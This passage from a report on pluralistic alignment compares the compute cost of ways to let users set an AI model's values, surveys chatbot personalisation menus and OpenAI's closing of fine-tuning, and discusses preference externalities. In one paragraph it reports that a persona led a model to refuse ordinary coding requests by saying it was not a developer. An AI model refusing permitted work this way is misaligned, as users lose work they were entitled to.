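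For guided decoding, the measurements are closer to the calculation. Timings by Lin and colleagues suggest that one 1.1-billion-parameter guide adds about 14 percent to the time, compared with 12.5 percent more arithmetic in the table. But they ran one answer at a time on an A40, so their timings are little help in estimating how much cache the guides would need in a batch of 256.

Nobody has timed all ten methods on the same server. The large gaps in the table, such as the one between steering and output mixing, should also appear on real hardware, but methods within a few milliseconds of each other could easily change order.

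Long shared instructions would also change how the methods rank. If the service added the writing app's 5,000 tokens of instructions to every request, private adapters would require a separate 655-megabyte cache of those instructions for each user. The caches for 256 users would take 168 gigabytes, but the chip has only 80, so about 90 requests would fit at once. A guide, or a written profile placed after the instructions, avoids the need for separate caches.

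### Changing the workload

With only a few users, a written preference takes the least compute because it needs no training. In a company with 100 employees whose requests rarely overlap, the chip spends 4.8 milliseconds per step reading weights for one person, and a 500-token profile adds only 0.02 milliseconds. Output mixing also adds little time, because the chip can do three times the arithmetic while it reads the shared weights. A guide still adds 0.6 milliseconds, because no other users share the reading of its weights. Storage matters little at this scale. By Sui and colleagues' count, the shared bank takes less space than private adapters once there are 17 users, but the total is then only about 150 megabytes.

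With very long answers, memory for the conversation becomes the main limit. For a 10,000-token answer, the average cache is about 680 megabytes, so the chip can hold only 93 requests alongside the weights. The profile reduces that to 85, one guide to 72 and output mixing to 31. Steering and the shared forms of adapter hardly change the number of requests, so they are the cheapest to run. The training cost also matters less, because it stays the same however much the model writes.

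If users can adjust ten aims instead of three, methods that need a model for each aim become impractical. Ten separate guides would add 125 percent to the arithmetic, and output mixing would need ten places in the batch for every request. Offering fully merged copies in steps of 0.1 would mean storing 92,378 models, or about 1.5 petabytes. One guide that reads the whole preference vector would still add 12.5 percent. Among the methods that train a single model to follow precise weights, putting the weights in the prompt would be slightly faster. If ten weights took 60 tokens, they would add 1.7 milliseconds per answer, compared with 2.1 for the guide. Steering and weighted adapters would add even less, but steering one aim disturbs the others more as the number of aims grows. Lin and colleagues tested their single guide on no more than three aims, so we don't know whether it could follow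 ten.

A much larger base model makes guided decoding more attractive. Suppose the service switches to a 70-billion-parameter model and keeps the 1-billion-parameter guide. The guide then adds 1.4 percent to the arithmetic, and its GPU time stays at 2.1 milliseconds per answer. The written profile's GPU time rises from 14 to about 85 milliseconds, summed over the chips the larger model needs. Even a 20-token line of weights would take 3.4 milliseconds, more than the guide. Steering and shared adapters could still take less compute to run, but the adapters must be trained on the large model. If training is counted, the guide probably takes the least compute of the methods that offer precise weights.

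There is some evidence that a small guide can steer a much larger model. Lin and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter guide with a frozen 65-billion-parameter model, which adds 11 percent to the arithmetic. PARM's mean inner product, which measures how well results match the user's weights, was 3.46, compared with 1.81 for separate guides and 2.94 for MOD-w2s. A guide seven times smaller would add less arithmetic, but it might not steer as well.

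On a phone, the most efficient choice for long-term use is an adapter merged into the weights, because there are no other users' requests to batch. A guide would slow the generation of every token and take up scarce memory. A written profile is more practical on a phone than on a server because the phone can keep its cache between conversations, but the cache still takes up 66 megabytes on the 8-billion-parameter model. That model's 16 gigabytes of weights are too much for most phones, so a phone would probably run a smaller or compressed model. A written profile is still better for someone who changes their mind often, because each change to a merged adapter would require another merge and perhaps more training.

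| Workload | Cheapest choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few users | Written preference | No training to pay for |
| Very long answers | Steering or shared adapters | Almost no extra cache |
| Many aims with precise weights | Weights in the prompt | One model covers every aim |
| Much larger base model | One small guide | No training of the large model |
| Phone | Merged adapter | No other users to batch with |

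### When the chosen values cost more than the method

The comparison so far assumes that every answer is 300 tokens long, whatever the user chose. But a user who chooses thoroughness will probably get longer answers, and the extra tokens can take more GPU time than the method that applies the choice. On the common workload, going from 300 to 600 tokens adds 13 milliseconds of GPU time, about as much as the written profile adds and six times as much as a guide.

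Three hundred tokens is roughly 225 English words, which is short for current models. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) asked models about 28 topics with no length limit, and their average answers ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3. In longer conversations about practical tasks, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recorded averages from 603 words per turn for Gemini 3 Flash to 1,708 for GPT-5.4. The choice of model can therefore affect length as much as the choice of values.

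Following a user's principles carefully can take especially large amounts of compute. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a list of principles in the system prompt, such as being friendly or presenting information in an age-appropriate way. They compared answering directly with drafting an answer, criticizing it against the principles and revising it if necessary. One version of the second method used extra prompts to guide the model through these steps, and the other trained the model to follow them without those prompts.

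| Approach | Average tokens read | Average tokens written | Tokens in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 724 | 238 | 238 |
| Prompted reflection | 2,682 | 805 | 284 |
| Trained reflection | 724 | 1,424 | 568 |

The principles took up the same space in the prompt for direct answers and trained reflection, but the models trained to reflect wrote six times as much. On the common workload, writing 1,424 tokens instead of 238 would add about 70 milliseconds of GPU time, five times as much as the written profile adds.

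The extra work improved the answers. On principles that the models hadn't seen in training, an AI judge preferred trained reflection to a direct answer in 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons. Human raters also preferred it, though their preferences were slightly weaker than the judge's across all the comparisons they checked. Because longer answers can impress judges, Bell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reflection using only cases where the trained model's answer was shorter. The win rates stayed about the same.

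Trained reflection uses 1,958 fewer input tokens than prompting but 619 more output tokens, so it is cheaper to run only if an output token costs less than about 3.2 times as much as an input token. The training run is an additional expense. Bell and colleagues penalized length in training, and a provider could strengthen that penalty.

A slider for thoroughness could have a large effect on inference cost even if both ends use the same mechanism. On a set of competition maths problems, Qwen3-32B normally wrote about 15,600 tokens of reasoning. Luo and Chen used their small guide to cut this by 29 percent, then reversed the setting and made the reasoning 26 percent longer. The thorough end would therefore use about 1.8 times as many reasoning tokens as the brief end. Across a mixed set of problems, an ordinary request for brevity cut the average response time by 12 percent, half as much as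 the guide did.

A persona's effect on output length depends on the model. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave models biographies of different people and then asked for computer code. With Claude Opus 4.8, a thorough engineer's biography increased output by 11 percent and a minimalist's reduced it by 33 percent. With GPT-5.5, both biographies reduced the provider's count of output tokens by a little over a fifth, although the visible answers given under the thorough engineer's biography were only 3 percent shorter.

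For a 300-token answer, the thorough engineer's 11 percent increase in length would add 1.3 milliseconds, more than twice the time added by putting weights in the prompt. The minimalist's shorter answers would save 3.6 milliseconds, more than offsetting the time added by a guide. Ji and colleagues also found that answers with an assigned role were systematically longer than answers without one, especially in Qwen models.

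But shorter answers don't always save money. The third biography in Salomon and colleagues' test described a research librarian, and Claude Opus 4.8 often responded that it wasn't a software developer. Twelve of its 60 responses contained no code. Output was 27 percent shorter than with no persona, but the share of tests that the code passed fell from 92 to 67 percent. Dividing the average number of tokens by that share gives about 1,390 for the librarian and 1,380 for no persona, so the saving disappears. Users who got no code would probably ask again, which would make the librarian persona more expensive.

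Caution can make responses shorter or longer. The one-line refusal in the hunting example is shorter than a list of animals, but an answer that explains the risks and suggests a safer alternative may be longer than either. In Bell and colleagues' tests, 91 percent of refusals after trained reflection offered an alternative, compared with 66 percent of those in direct answers. To learn how a caution setting affects inference cost, a provider has to measure refusals and full answers separately, since the average could hide both effects.

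A user's tone can change the response length even when the user hasn't chosen any values. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 35 percent longer responses to rude prompts than to neutral ones, while GPT-4o gave its shortest answers to rude prompts. These are older models, but the result is a reason to test settings on prompts from many different people before setting a price.

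### How many users an option needs

A setting also has costs that don't depend on how often people use it, such as design, training and safety tests. Let F be this fixed cost, v the yearly value to the provider of each user who chooses the option, and c the yearly cost of serving that user. With n users, the option brings in vn and costs F + cn. It breaks even in its first year when these are equal:

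$$vn=F+cn\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n=\frac{F}{v-c}$$

The formula works only if v is greater than c. Otherwise the provider loses money on every user, and adding users increases the loss.

This example uses invented figures to compare two ways of offering the same option. A trained version costs $50,000 to set up and $1 a year per user. A prompted version costs $500 to set up and $1.50 a year per user, with the higher annual cost due to the prompt lengthening every input. Each user is worth $3 a year in both cases.

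| Version | F | v | c | Users needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | $50,000 | $3.00 | $1.00 | 25,000 |
| Prompted | $500 | $3.00 | $1.50 | 334 |

The prompted version breaks even with far fewer users, but the trained version gains 50 cents more per user each year. Setting up the trained version costs 49,500 dollars more, so it needs 99,000 users to recover the difference in a year. Between 25,000 and 99,000 users, the trained version makes a smaller profit than the prompted one.

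Longer answers raise c. If the option makes the model thorough enough to raise the prompted version's cost from 1.50 to 2.75 dollars per user, the provider keeps only 25 cents per user and needs 2,000 users to break even. At 3 dollars per user, the provider could not break even with any number of users.

On the common workload, the invented serving costs are much higher than the hardware costs. At ten answers a day, a written profile adds less than 3 cents a year per user in chip rent. If c were 3 cents, the prompted version would need 169 users. The trained version would need 16,667 even if serving were free, because its threshold comes mostly from the $50,000 setup cost.

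## What providers offer and how far cost explains it

In late 2026, the settings menus of the big chatbots mostly offer a choice of tone, rather than sliders for caution, bluntness and other values. Serving cost alone probably doesn't explain this, because putting a user's value weights in the prompt adds only about 31 cents of chip rent per million answers on the common workload.

### The settings on offer

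ChatGPT has the most detailed menu. Users can keep the Default style or pick one of six named personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI gives sample answers to a user who writes, "They read my message an hour ago. Am I overthinking this?" The Efficient answer begins "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly one begins "Probably. But that's not a moral failing." The chosen style applies to every chat, including existing ones, but it doesn't affect some output, such as computer code. OpenAI says changing the personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows.

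OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes four more settings, which let users choose more or less warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis. Turning down warmth or enthusiasm should leave an answer as long and complete as before, so those two settings should add little to the compute needed to generate it. If users can also leave each of the four at its default, the menus allow 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, the settings probably work as an extension of custom instructions, which would make them text in the prompt.

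Anthropic is removing its equivalent menu. *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features* describes the older system, which let users write account-wide preferences, write separate instructions for a project, and choose a style. The original presets were Formal, Concise and Explanatory, and *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style* also describes custom styles built from a sample of the user's writing. The three presets disappear with the menu, according to *Styles are moving to skills*. Custom styles become skills, which stay off until the user enables them and then types a command such as "/concise-pirate-style". Users who want short answers everywhere can ask for them in Claude's general instructions.

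Gemini users state their preferences in free text. The examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include always suggesting vegetarian recipes and remembering that the user doesn't own a car. For office documents, Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions* suggests stating a role or a preferred tone, such as "professional but enthusiastic". In September, Google's *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) announced that these instructions, which already worked in Docs, also apply in Gmail, Drive, Chat, Slides and Sheets.

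Users of Muse, Meta's new personal agent, can name it, give it an avatar and customize how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). They can also tell it to forget things it has learned about them, as Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains. Meta AI, the company's other assistant, adapts to people automatically. Meta says it uses age, gender and interests drawn from activity on its platforms. This personalizes the assistant but doesn't let users choose its values.

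Grok gives users the most choice. xAI (2025) tells users that they can ask for an "unhinged" Grok, which may be offensive. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* lists modes including conspiracy, argumentative, romantic, sexy and therapist, and finds that modes change the limits on content as well as the tone. LatestLY's *Grok Web New Update* also reports Formal, Socratic and Concise presets. However, xAI's *FAQ* says that enabling adult content does not turn off moderation, and that Grok blocks some categories whatever the user's settings or subscription.

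| Assistant | Tone and format | Content | Closest setting to a value tradeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Six personalities besides Default, four more-or-less settings | Custom instructions, memory | Candid personality, less warmth |
| Claude | Written instructions, custom styles as skills | Project instructions | Written instructions |
| Gemini | Written instructions | Saved facts and preferences | Written instructions |
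| Grok | Presets and personas | Adult-content setting, modes | Argumentative, conspiracy and unhinged modes |
| Muse | Communication style | Remembered preferences | Communication style |

ChatGPT's Candid personality does offer a value tradeoff, between bluntness and tact, but only at one fixed level. None of the menus above has a labelled control for how much risk to accept in exchange for a more useful answer. A hunter who finds Claude or ChatGPT too cautious has to say so in words.

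### What users may change by asking

OpenAI once described something closer to that control in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). It wrote that AI should be "customizable by each user up to limits defined by society," and planned to let people define their AI's values within broad bounds. It accepted that other people, OpenAI included, would strongly disagree with some of the resulting answers. It also warned that extreme customization could help malicious users and produce flattering AIs that amplify people's existing beliefs.

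The company's Model Spec, a public rulebook for how its models should behave, now sets those bounds by giving each rule a level of authority. In the September 2025 version, developers and users can't override rules at the top two levels, root and system. Developers can change lower-level rules, and users can change what the developers leave open. Guidelines, the lowest level, cover much of the default style. Even hints in the context can override them, so a user who writes in slang can get a more casual answer without asking for one.

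Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, sets a similar hierarchy. Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) adjust the defaults within them, and users adjust what the operator allows. Users can ask for profanity or harsh feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. Claude should scrutinize requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

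That last permission lets a user shift the tradeoff between helpfulness and caution with one sentence of perhaps 20 tokens. Providers' rules therefore allow users more choices than their menus show.

### How OpenAI withdrew fine-tuning

These companies have never offered chatbot users a private model, but OpenAI's business customers could get something close to one through self-serve fine-tuning. A developer uploaded example answers, and OpenAI trained a customized version of its model on them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. By April 2024, thousands of organizations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024).

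OpenAI is now closing it in stages. The dates come from its current retirement schedule and, for October, from the August version of its *Deprecations*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't train new ones |
| October 23, 2026 | Scheduled closure of fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano models |
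| January 6, 2027 | Nobody can start a new training job |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o close, along with their fine-tuned versions |

Existing custom models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI's guide lists only three models that customers can train on example answers, all versions of GPT-4.1, and OpenAI will retire all three by January 14. Training ends eight days earlier, so a model trained on the final day will run for about a week, unless OpenAI agrees to sell the customer dedicated capacity afterwards, which it says may be possible in some cases.

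OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is "now cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses require fine-tuning. Cost is therefore one of OpenAI's stated reasons, but the email doesn't make clear whether prompting is cheaper for OpenAI, its customers or both.

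One problem with the claim about demand is that customers could train GPT-4.1 but not GPT-5.5, so anyone choosing between the two approaches in 2026 was comparing a customized old model with an uncustomized new one. Fewer people would then choose fine-tuning, even if a customized GPT-5.5 would have suited them best. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one developer describes using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters because a prompt with retrieved text couldn't keep a personality consistent.

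Outsiders have guessed at other motives. A developer in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered whether OpenAI wanted to save money, and another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, thought fine-tuning might return once OpenAI had spare computing power. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) suggests that either the largest models have become good enough to need less adjustment, or the labs are concentrating on a few uses, such as coding, and training their models to work best inside the labs' own software.

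### Who still trains and hosts custom models

Sawers reports that in May 2026 companies could still buy managed fine-tuning from other firms, for Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and for Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Mistral still documents fine-tuning. It recommends starting with prompts, which are faster and take fewer resources, but lists "works significantly better than prompting" among the benefits of fine-tuning. Anyone with an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, can train a LoRA adapter for it without a provider's permission.

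In 2025, OpenAI charged 3 dollars per million input tokens and 12 per million output tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, compared with 2 and 8 for the ordinary model. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini cost twice as much as the ordinary version. This markup of 50 to 100 percent is far smaller than the almost 300-fold rise in GPU time for separate full copies, so OpenAI either shared hardware between custom models or charged less than they cost to run.

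Whether customers share a chip matters far more than the training itself. Suppose a business has its own version of the 8-billion-parameter model from the common workload. It can rent a whole H100 at 2 dollars an hour, which comes to 48 dollars a day however little it uses the chip. Or it can keep its customization as an unmerged adapter on a chip that also serves other customers. These are calculated costs on the ideal chip, and hosting companies' prices would be higher:

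| Answers per day | Dedicated chip, per million answers | Adapter on a busy shared chip, per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,800 dollars | 7.60 dollars |
| 1 million | 48 dollars | 7.60 dollars |
| 6.7 million (a full chip) | 7.20 dollars | 7.60 dollars |

A business that needs millions of answers a day can use all of a dedicated chip's capacity, but for one person asking ten questions a day, the chip would cost $4.80 per answer.

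### What cost explains

These numbers are good evidence that cost shapes the form of customization. Private full models are far too expensive for ordinary users, and text avoids the per-user training that private adapters need. A fixed menu also lets users with the same settings share a prefix cache. Even at 500 tokens each, caches for all 567 of ChatGPT's combinations would take about 37 gigabytes on the 8-billion-parameter model.

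Rinat Abdullin, who founded the AI consultancy BitGN, makes the same case from experience. Sawers quotes him as saying that fine-tuning works but, compared with better prompts and tools, is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users. Laurie Voss of Arize, which monitors AI systems, says a few firms with their own machine-learning teams are training models more than ever, while everyone else has moved to adjusting prompts and tools.

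Cost explains much less about which settings providers offer. The instructions "Be less warm" and "be less cautious" are about the same length, and the server processes them in the same way. The second could lead to longer answers, but a provider could limit their length, as OpenAI does for warmth. If OpenAI can afford to offer a warmth setting in ChatGPT, it can afford to offer a prompted caution setting. Anthropic is also unlikely to be dropping the Concise preset to save computation, since concise answers take the least computation to generate.

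Providers also pay for personal features that use far more computing than a paragraph of preferences. Each of Meta's Muse agents runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a private portion of a server that has its own browser but not its own copy of the language model. Meta still offers a free tier, and an executive told Axios that the 20- and 100-dollar monthly subscriptions help cover the computing costs of heavy users. xAI tells subscribers that a chat message uses little compute, while a high-quality video or a long coding task uses far more. Anthropic's *Personalization and settings* lists Claude's effort and thinking settings beside its other personalization features. These companies set usage limits or charge for expensive uses.

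A precise slider would need a training run as well as serving capacity, so cost is a stronger reason not to offer one. But with the invented figures from the previous section, a trained option breaks even at 25,000 users, or one in a thousand users of a chatbot with 25 million. Even if the real setup cost were ten times as high, only about one in a hundred would need to choose it.

### The rival explanations

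Any explanation has two things to account for: why OpenAI replaced custom training with prompts, and why menus offer warmth but not caution.

| Explanation | What a firm has said | Why prompts replaced training | Why there is no caution setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving cost | OpenAI: prompting is cheaper and faster | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Better instruction-following | OpenAI: newer models are much better at it | Good fit | Poor fit |
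| Retraining for new base models | OpenAI publishes retirement dates but doesn't give this as a reason | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Safety testing | OpenAI: it tests every fine-tuned model | Partial fit | Good fit |
| Legal exposure | xAI: some content is off limits whatever the settings | Weak evidence | Plausible |
| Low demand | OpenAI: fewer uses require fine-tuning | Good fit, but with the problem above | Unknown |

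Tan, Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support for the claim about instruction-following, since their prompts nearly matched private adapters on classification. But a model that follows instructions better should also follow an instruction about caution better, so this explanation makes it harder to understand why the setting is missing.

Retraining matters mostly because it makes custom models more expensive. Under OpenAI's schedule, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 is available for 16 months and GPT-4.1 for 21. An adapter trained on either is useless once that model closes, whereas a user can paste a written preference into the next model, even if the new model interprets it a little differently. On the common workload, the private adapters that take longest to train would lose their base model years before they recovered their training time, while the quickest would recover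 it in under two months. So frequent model changes rule out some private adapters on cost grounds, but not all. The parts of OpenAI's email that Sawers quotes don't mention retraining, so its role in the decision is an inference.

Safety testing is the explanation that best fits the settings providers offer. OpenAI checks each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm, including self-harm, hate and illicit advice, and blocks any model that fails too often in one of them. A caution setting would change the behaviour these checks measure, so OpenAI would have more reason to repeat them than it does for a personality that changes only tone. That is a reason not to offer a caution setting even if serving it were free, though OpenAI hasn't given it as the reason.

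There is little evidence about legal exposure beyond common sense. If a user writes an instruction to take more risks, the provider can at least point out that the user wrote it. That defence would be harder to make for a "less cautious" button that the provider designed and advertised. Grok's adult-content setting shows that a firm can sell looser content limits and still keep some prohibitions, which in Grok's case xAI ties partly to its legal duty to report certain material. Legal risk is therefore a reason to limit a caution setting, but not to leave it out altogether.

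### How many people change the defaults

Low demand would be the simplest explanation, and usage data could test it directly, but the share of people who change ChatGPT's personality or Claude's instructions doesn't appear to be public. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, writes that most people have never opened ChatGPT's tone settings, which had then been available for about ten months. This is plausible, but it is a columnist's impression, given without figures.

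Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret. People who never open the menu may like the default, not know the menu exists, or type "be blunt" into the chat instead. Someone with no interest in emoji levels might still care a lot about whether an assistant will discuss drug doses frankly. A provider could test this by showing a caution setting to a random sample of adult users, within its existing safety rules, and counting how many change it and still have it changed a month later.

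## Consequences for pluralism

A caution setting would give users steerable pluralism, one of the three kinds that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues define in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Suppose a user asks whether their 80-year-old father should give up driving, and that 60 percent of people in their country would say he should, while 40 percent would leave the decision to him.

| Kind of pluralism | Definition | What users hear about the father |
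|---|---|---|
| Steerable | The answer faithfully follows a chosen perspective | A user who puts independence first hears the case for leaving it to him |
| Overton | The answer contains every reasonable view | Everyone hears both views |
| Distributional | The model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would | 60 percent of users hear that he should stop, and 40 percent that it's his decision |

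A view counts as reasonable here if there is some evidence for it but no proof, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

Someone still has to decide which views to include. With Overton pluralism, if the window is too wide, the model gives weak views the same standing as strong ones. With steerable pluralism, the provider has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad one such as "conservative" can turn into a stereotype. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It is useful for simulating a survey, but the user with the elderly father would get an answer picked at random.

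A preference vector that puts a weight of 0.7 on independence and 0.3 on safety also makes sense only if enough extra safety can make up for a loss of independence. Many philosophers who believe in several basic values deny that people can trade them off this way, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that benchmarks for adjustable tradeoffs don't fit that view. A written instruction can at least state a rule that allows no tradeoff, such as "never suggest going behind my father's back."

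### What each kind costs

Steerable pluralism needs one answer per question. On the common workload, a written profile adds about 14 milliseconds of GPU time to that answer, and a line of preference weights adds 0.6 milliseconds.

A model can also provide Overton pluralism in one call by covering several views in a longer answer. Doubling the answer to 600 tokens adds about as much GPU time as the profile does. Long chatbot answers often include a few perspectives already, according to work reviewed in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to present several views by itself.

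Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, spread the work over several models instead. They trained six community models, each with 7 billion parameters, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media posts, mostly from the United States. A separate main model uses their comments differently for each kind of pluralism:

| Kind of pluralism | What the models do | Model calls |
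|---|---|---|
| Overton | Write six comments, then one summary | 7 |
| Steerable | Write six comments, pick the best match, then write one answer | 8 |
| Distributional | Write six comments, then work out answer probabilities from each | 12 |

Counting calls overstates how much compute the distributional mode uses, because the last six calls only read text and score the answer options. The steerable mode wastes compute because it generates six comments and uses only one.

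Feng and colleagues argue that a few 7-billion-parameter models add little to the compute used by a main model with hundreds of billions of parameters. This is fair for the compute the small models use to write their comments, but the main model also has to read those comments. With a 200-token question, a 300-token answer and six comments of 150 tokens each, the main model processes 1,400 tokens instead of 500.

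If everything ran on the 8-billion-parameter model from the common workload, the comments would take about 46 milliseconds of GPU time and the summary 38. GPU rental would cost 47 dollars per million answers, compared with 7 dollars for plain answers. Users would also wait more than a second longer for the first word, because the summary can't start until the comments are finished.

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gets its six comments from a single model by steering it in six directions. A classifier picks the six values most relevant to the question from a list of 31, which includes benevolence and karma. The model writes one comment for each value, and a main model summarizes them, so the Overton mode again takes seven calls. Each comment is steered in only one direction, so conflicting values don't interfere with each other within a comment.

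Choosing the values took 6.6 seconds on a CPU. Generating the comments with Llama-3-8B then took 46 seconds on a V100, an old GPU. The comments don't depend on one another, so a busy server could generate them in parallel and come much closer to the calculated figures.

Zheng and colleagues tested coverage on health dilemmas that come with a list of relevant values. The table shows the average percentage of those values that an answer reflected. Ethos, from *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), prompts one model to respond in several roles.

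| Main model | Plain answer | Modular Pluralism | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.9 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

Seven calls don't guarantee a broader answer. Modular Pluralism had beaten plain answers in its original tests, but when Zheng and colleagues tried it with seven main models, it covered fewer values than a plain answer with six of them. Its community models were trained on political news, so they may add little to answers about medicine. VISPA beat the plain answer with all seven models, by 4 to 16 points.

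Most of VISPA's coverage seems to come from writing six different comments, regardless of which values they express. With Llama-2-7B, six values picked at random gave 34.0 percent coverage, so a provider could probably skip the classifier for Overton answers. The classifier mattered more in the distributional mode, where relevant values reduced the distance to people's actual answers from 0.28 to 0.18, where 0 is a perfect match.

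Distributional pluralism can use one estimate for all users. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) write many prompts that give a model different attitudes and have each version answer a survey. They then find the weights that make the combined answers match the public's known answers to some of the questions, and check the match on the rest. This costs about 80 cents per survey. The cost grows with the number of questions and prompts, so it would not rise with the number of people who read the results.

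However, the estimate's quality depends on the choice of population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone claiming pluralism should specify whose judgments define success, whether everybody's, a country's or a smaller group's.

### What people want and what models supply

These costs matter only if people want different answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models, mostly about values and controversial subjects. Each participant opened a conversation, saw replies from up to four models and rated them. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of getting the top rating in the first round of a conversation. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall.

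People who favour different models may still share the same values, because refusals, length and formatting also affected the ratings, and small samples gave unstable rankings. Participants also disagreed about whether they wanted a model to share their values. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 on average, while value alignment averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides.

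Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) isolated values more carefully in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help, and prepared answers that expressed different values. For most requests, the answers varied along one of two dimensions: religious and traditional values versus secular ones, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. About 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India each saw 20 requests and picked their favourite answers.

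In every country studied, people's choices ranged widely around a balanced average. The 21 language models tested gave narrower and less balanced answers. In English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, a range that included only 41 percent of the human scores. Sampling more answers helped little, as only 15 percent of sets of four included one with traditional values.

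People differ more than models do by default, but the models could produce the missing answers when asked. Zhang and colleagues prompted them to generate four responses "that represent diverse values", without naming any values, and the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent. The models tested are no longer the newest, and the AI judge that classified their answers was 80 to 91 percent accurate on labelled examples. But errors of that size are too small to explain the gap.

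### Preferences that too few people share

When an option needs many users to cover its cost, people with unusual preferences are left out. In the break-even example, which uses invented figures, a trained option needs 25,000 users and a prompted one needs 334, so a group of only 200 people who share a preference would get neither.

A preference externality is the effect that other people's tastes have on what a market offers you. Waldfogel's first example in *Preference Externalities* (1999) is a person who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota. A restaurant has fixed costs, so it will open only if enough other people in Fargo want Afghan food too. Waldfogel studied this effect in 246 American radio markets and found that the number of stations aimed at Black listeners grew with the Black population but not with the white population.

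Other people's tastes can also do harm. Suppose a fruit shop needs ten customers to stay open. Five people eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will buy apples if they have to, so the town has an apple shop. Then five people arrive who eat only bananas. A banana shop can now attract ten customers, which leaves the apple shop with five, so the apple shop closes. If a shop needed only one customer, both would survive.

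In radio, Waldfogel found weaker evidence for harm than for benefits within a group. Newspapers are a clearer case because most American cities had only one major daily. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of his book *The Tyranny of the Market*, Black residents were less likely to subscribe in cities with larger white populations, where the paper catered more to white readers.

The analogy mostly fails for settings that users write themselves. The user does the setup work, so a preference nobody else shares is as easy to add as a popular one. Serving the rare preference takes slightly more compute because a popular preset can stay in the prefix cache, but caching saves only about 8 milliseconds of GPU time per answer. Waldfogel himself expected lower fixed costs to ease the problem.

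The analogy fits the base model much better. Like a city's only newspaper, the base model has a large fixed cost and one default character, and a change that pleases most people can make it worse for the rest. In a small example from PRISM, Kirk and colleagues let different groups of 100 Americans choose a model for everyone. When all the choosers were white, the average result for the whole population was slightly better than with a representative group, but non-white participants were worse off.

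The base model also limits what a prompt can achieve. In the tests by Mahbub and colleagues, examples in the prompt helped much more for some countries than for others. A Brazilian user's profile may therefore help less than a Turkish user's, even though it takes as much compute. Human answers can help fill such gaps. Collecting them on the questions where the model's predictions of a group's views were least certain worked substantially better than collecting the same number on arbitrary questions. But somebody has to collect these answers for each group, which brings back a fixed cost.

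Less choice for minorities doesn't prove that a market treats them unfairly. *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel) makes this point about radio. If an option costs $50,000 to train and would be worth $3 a year to each of 200 people, leaving it out may be reasonable. The complaint is stronger when a default fits a large minority badly and a cheap prompt could fix it.

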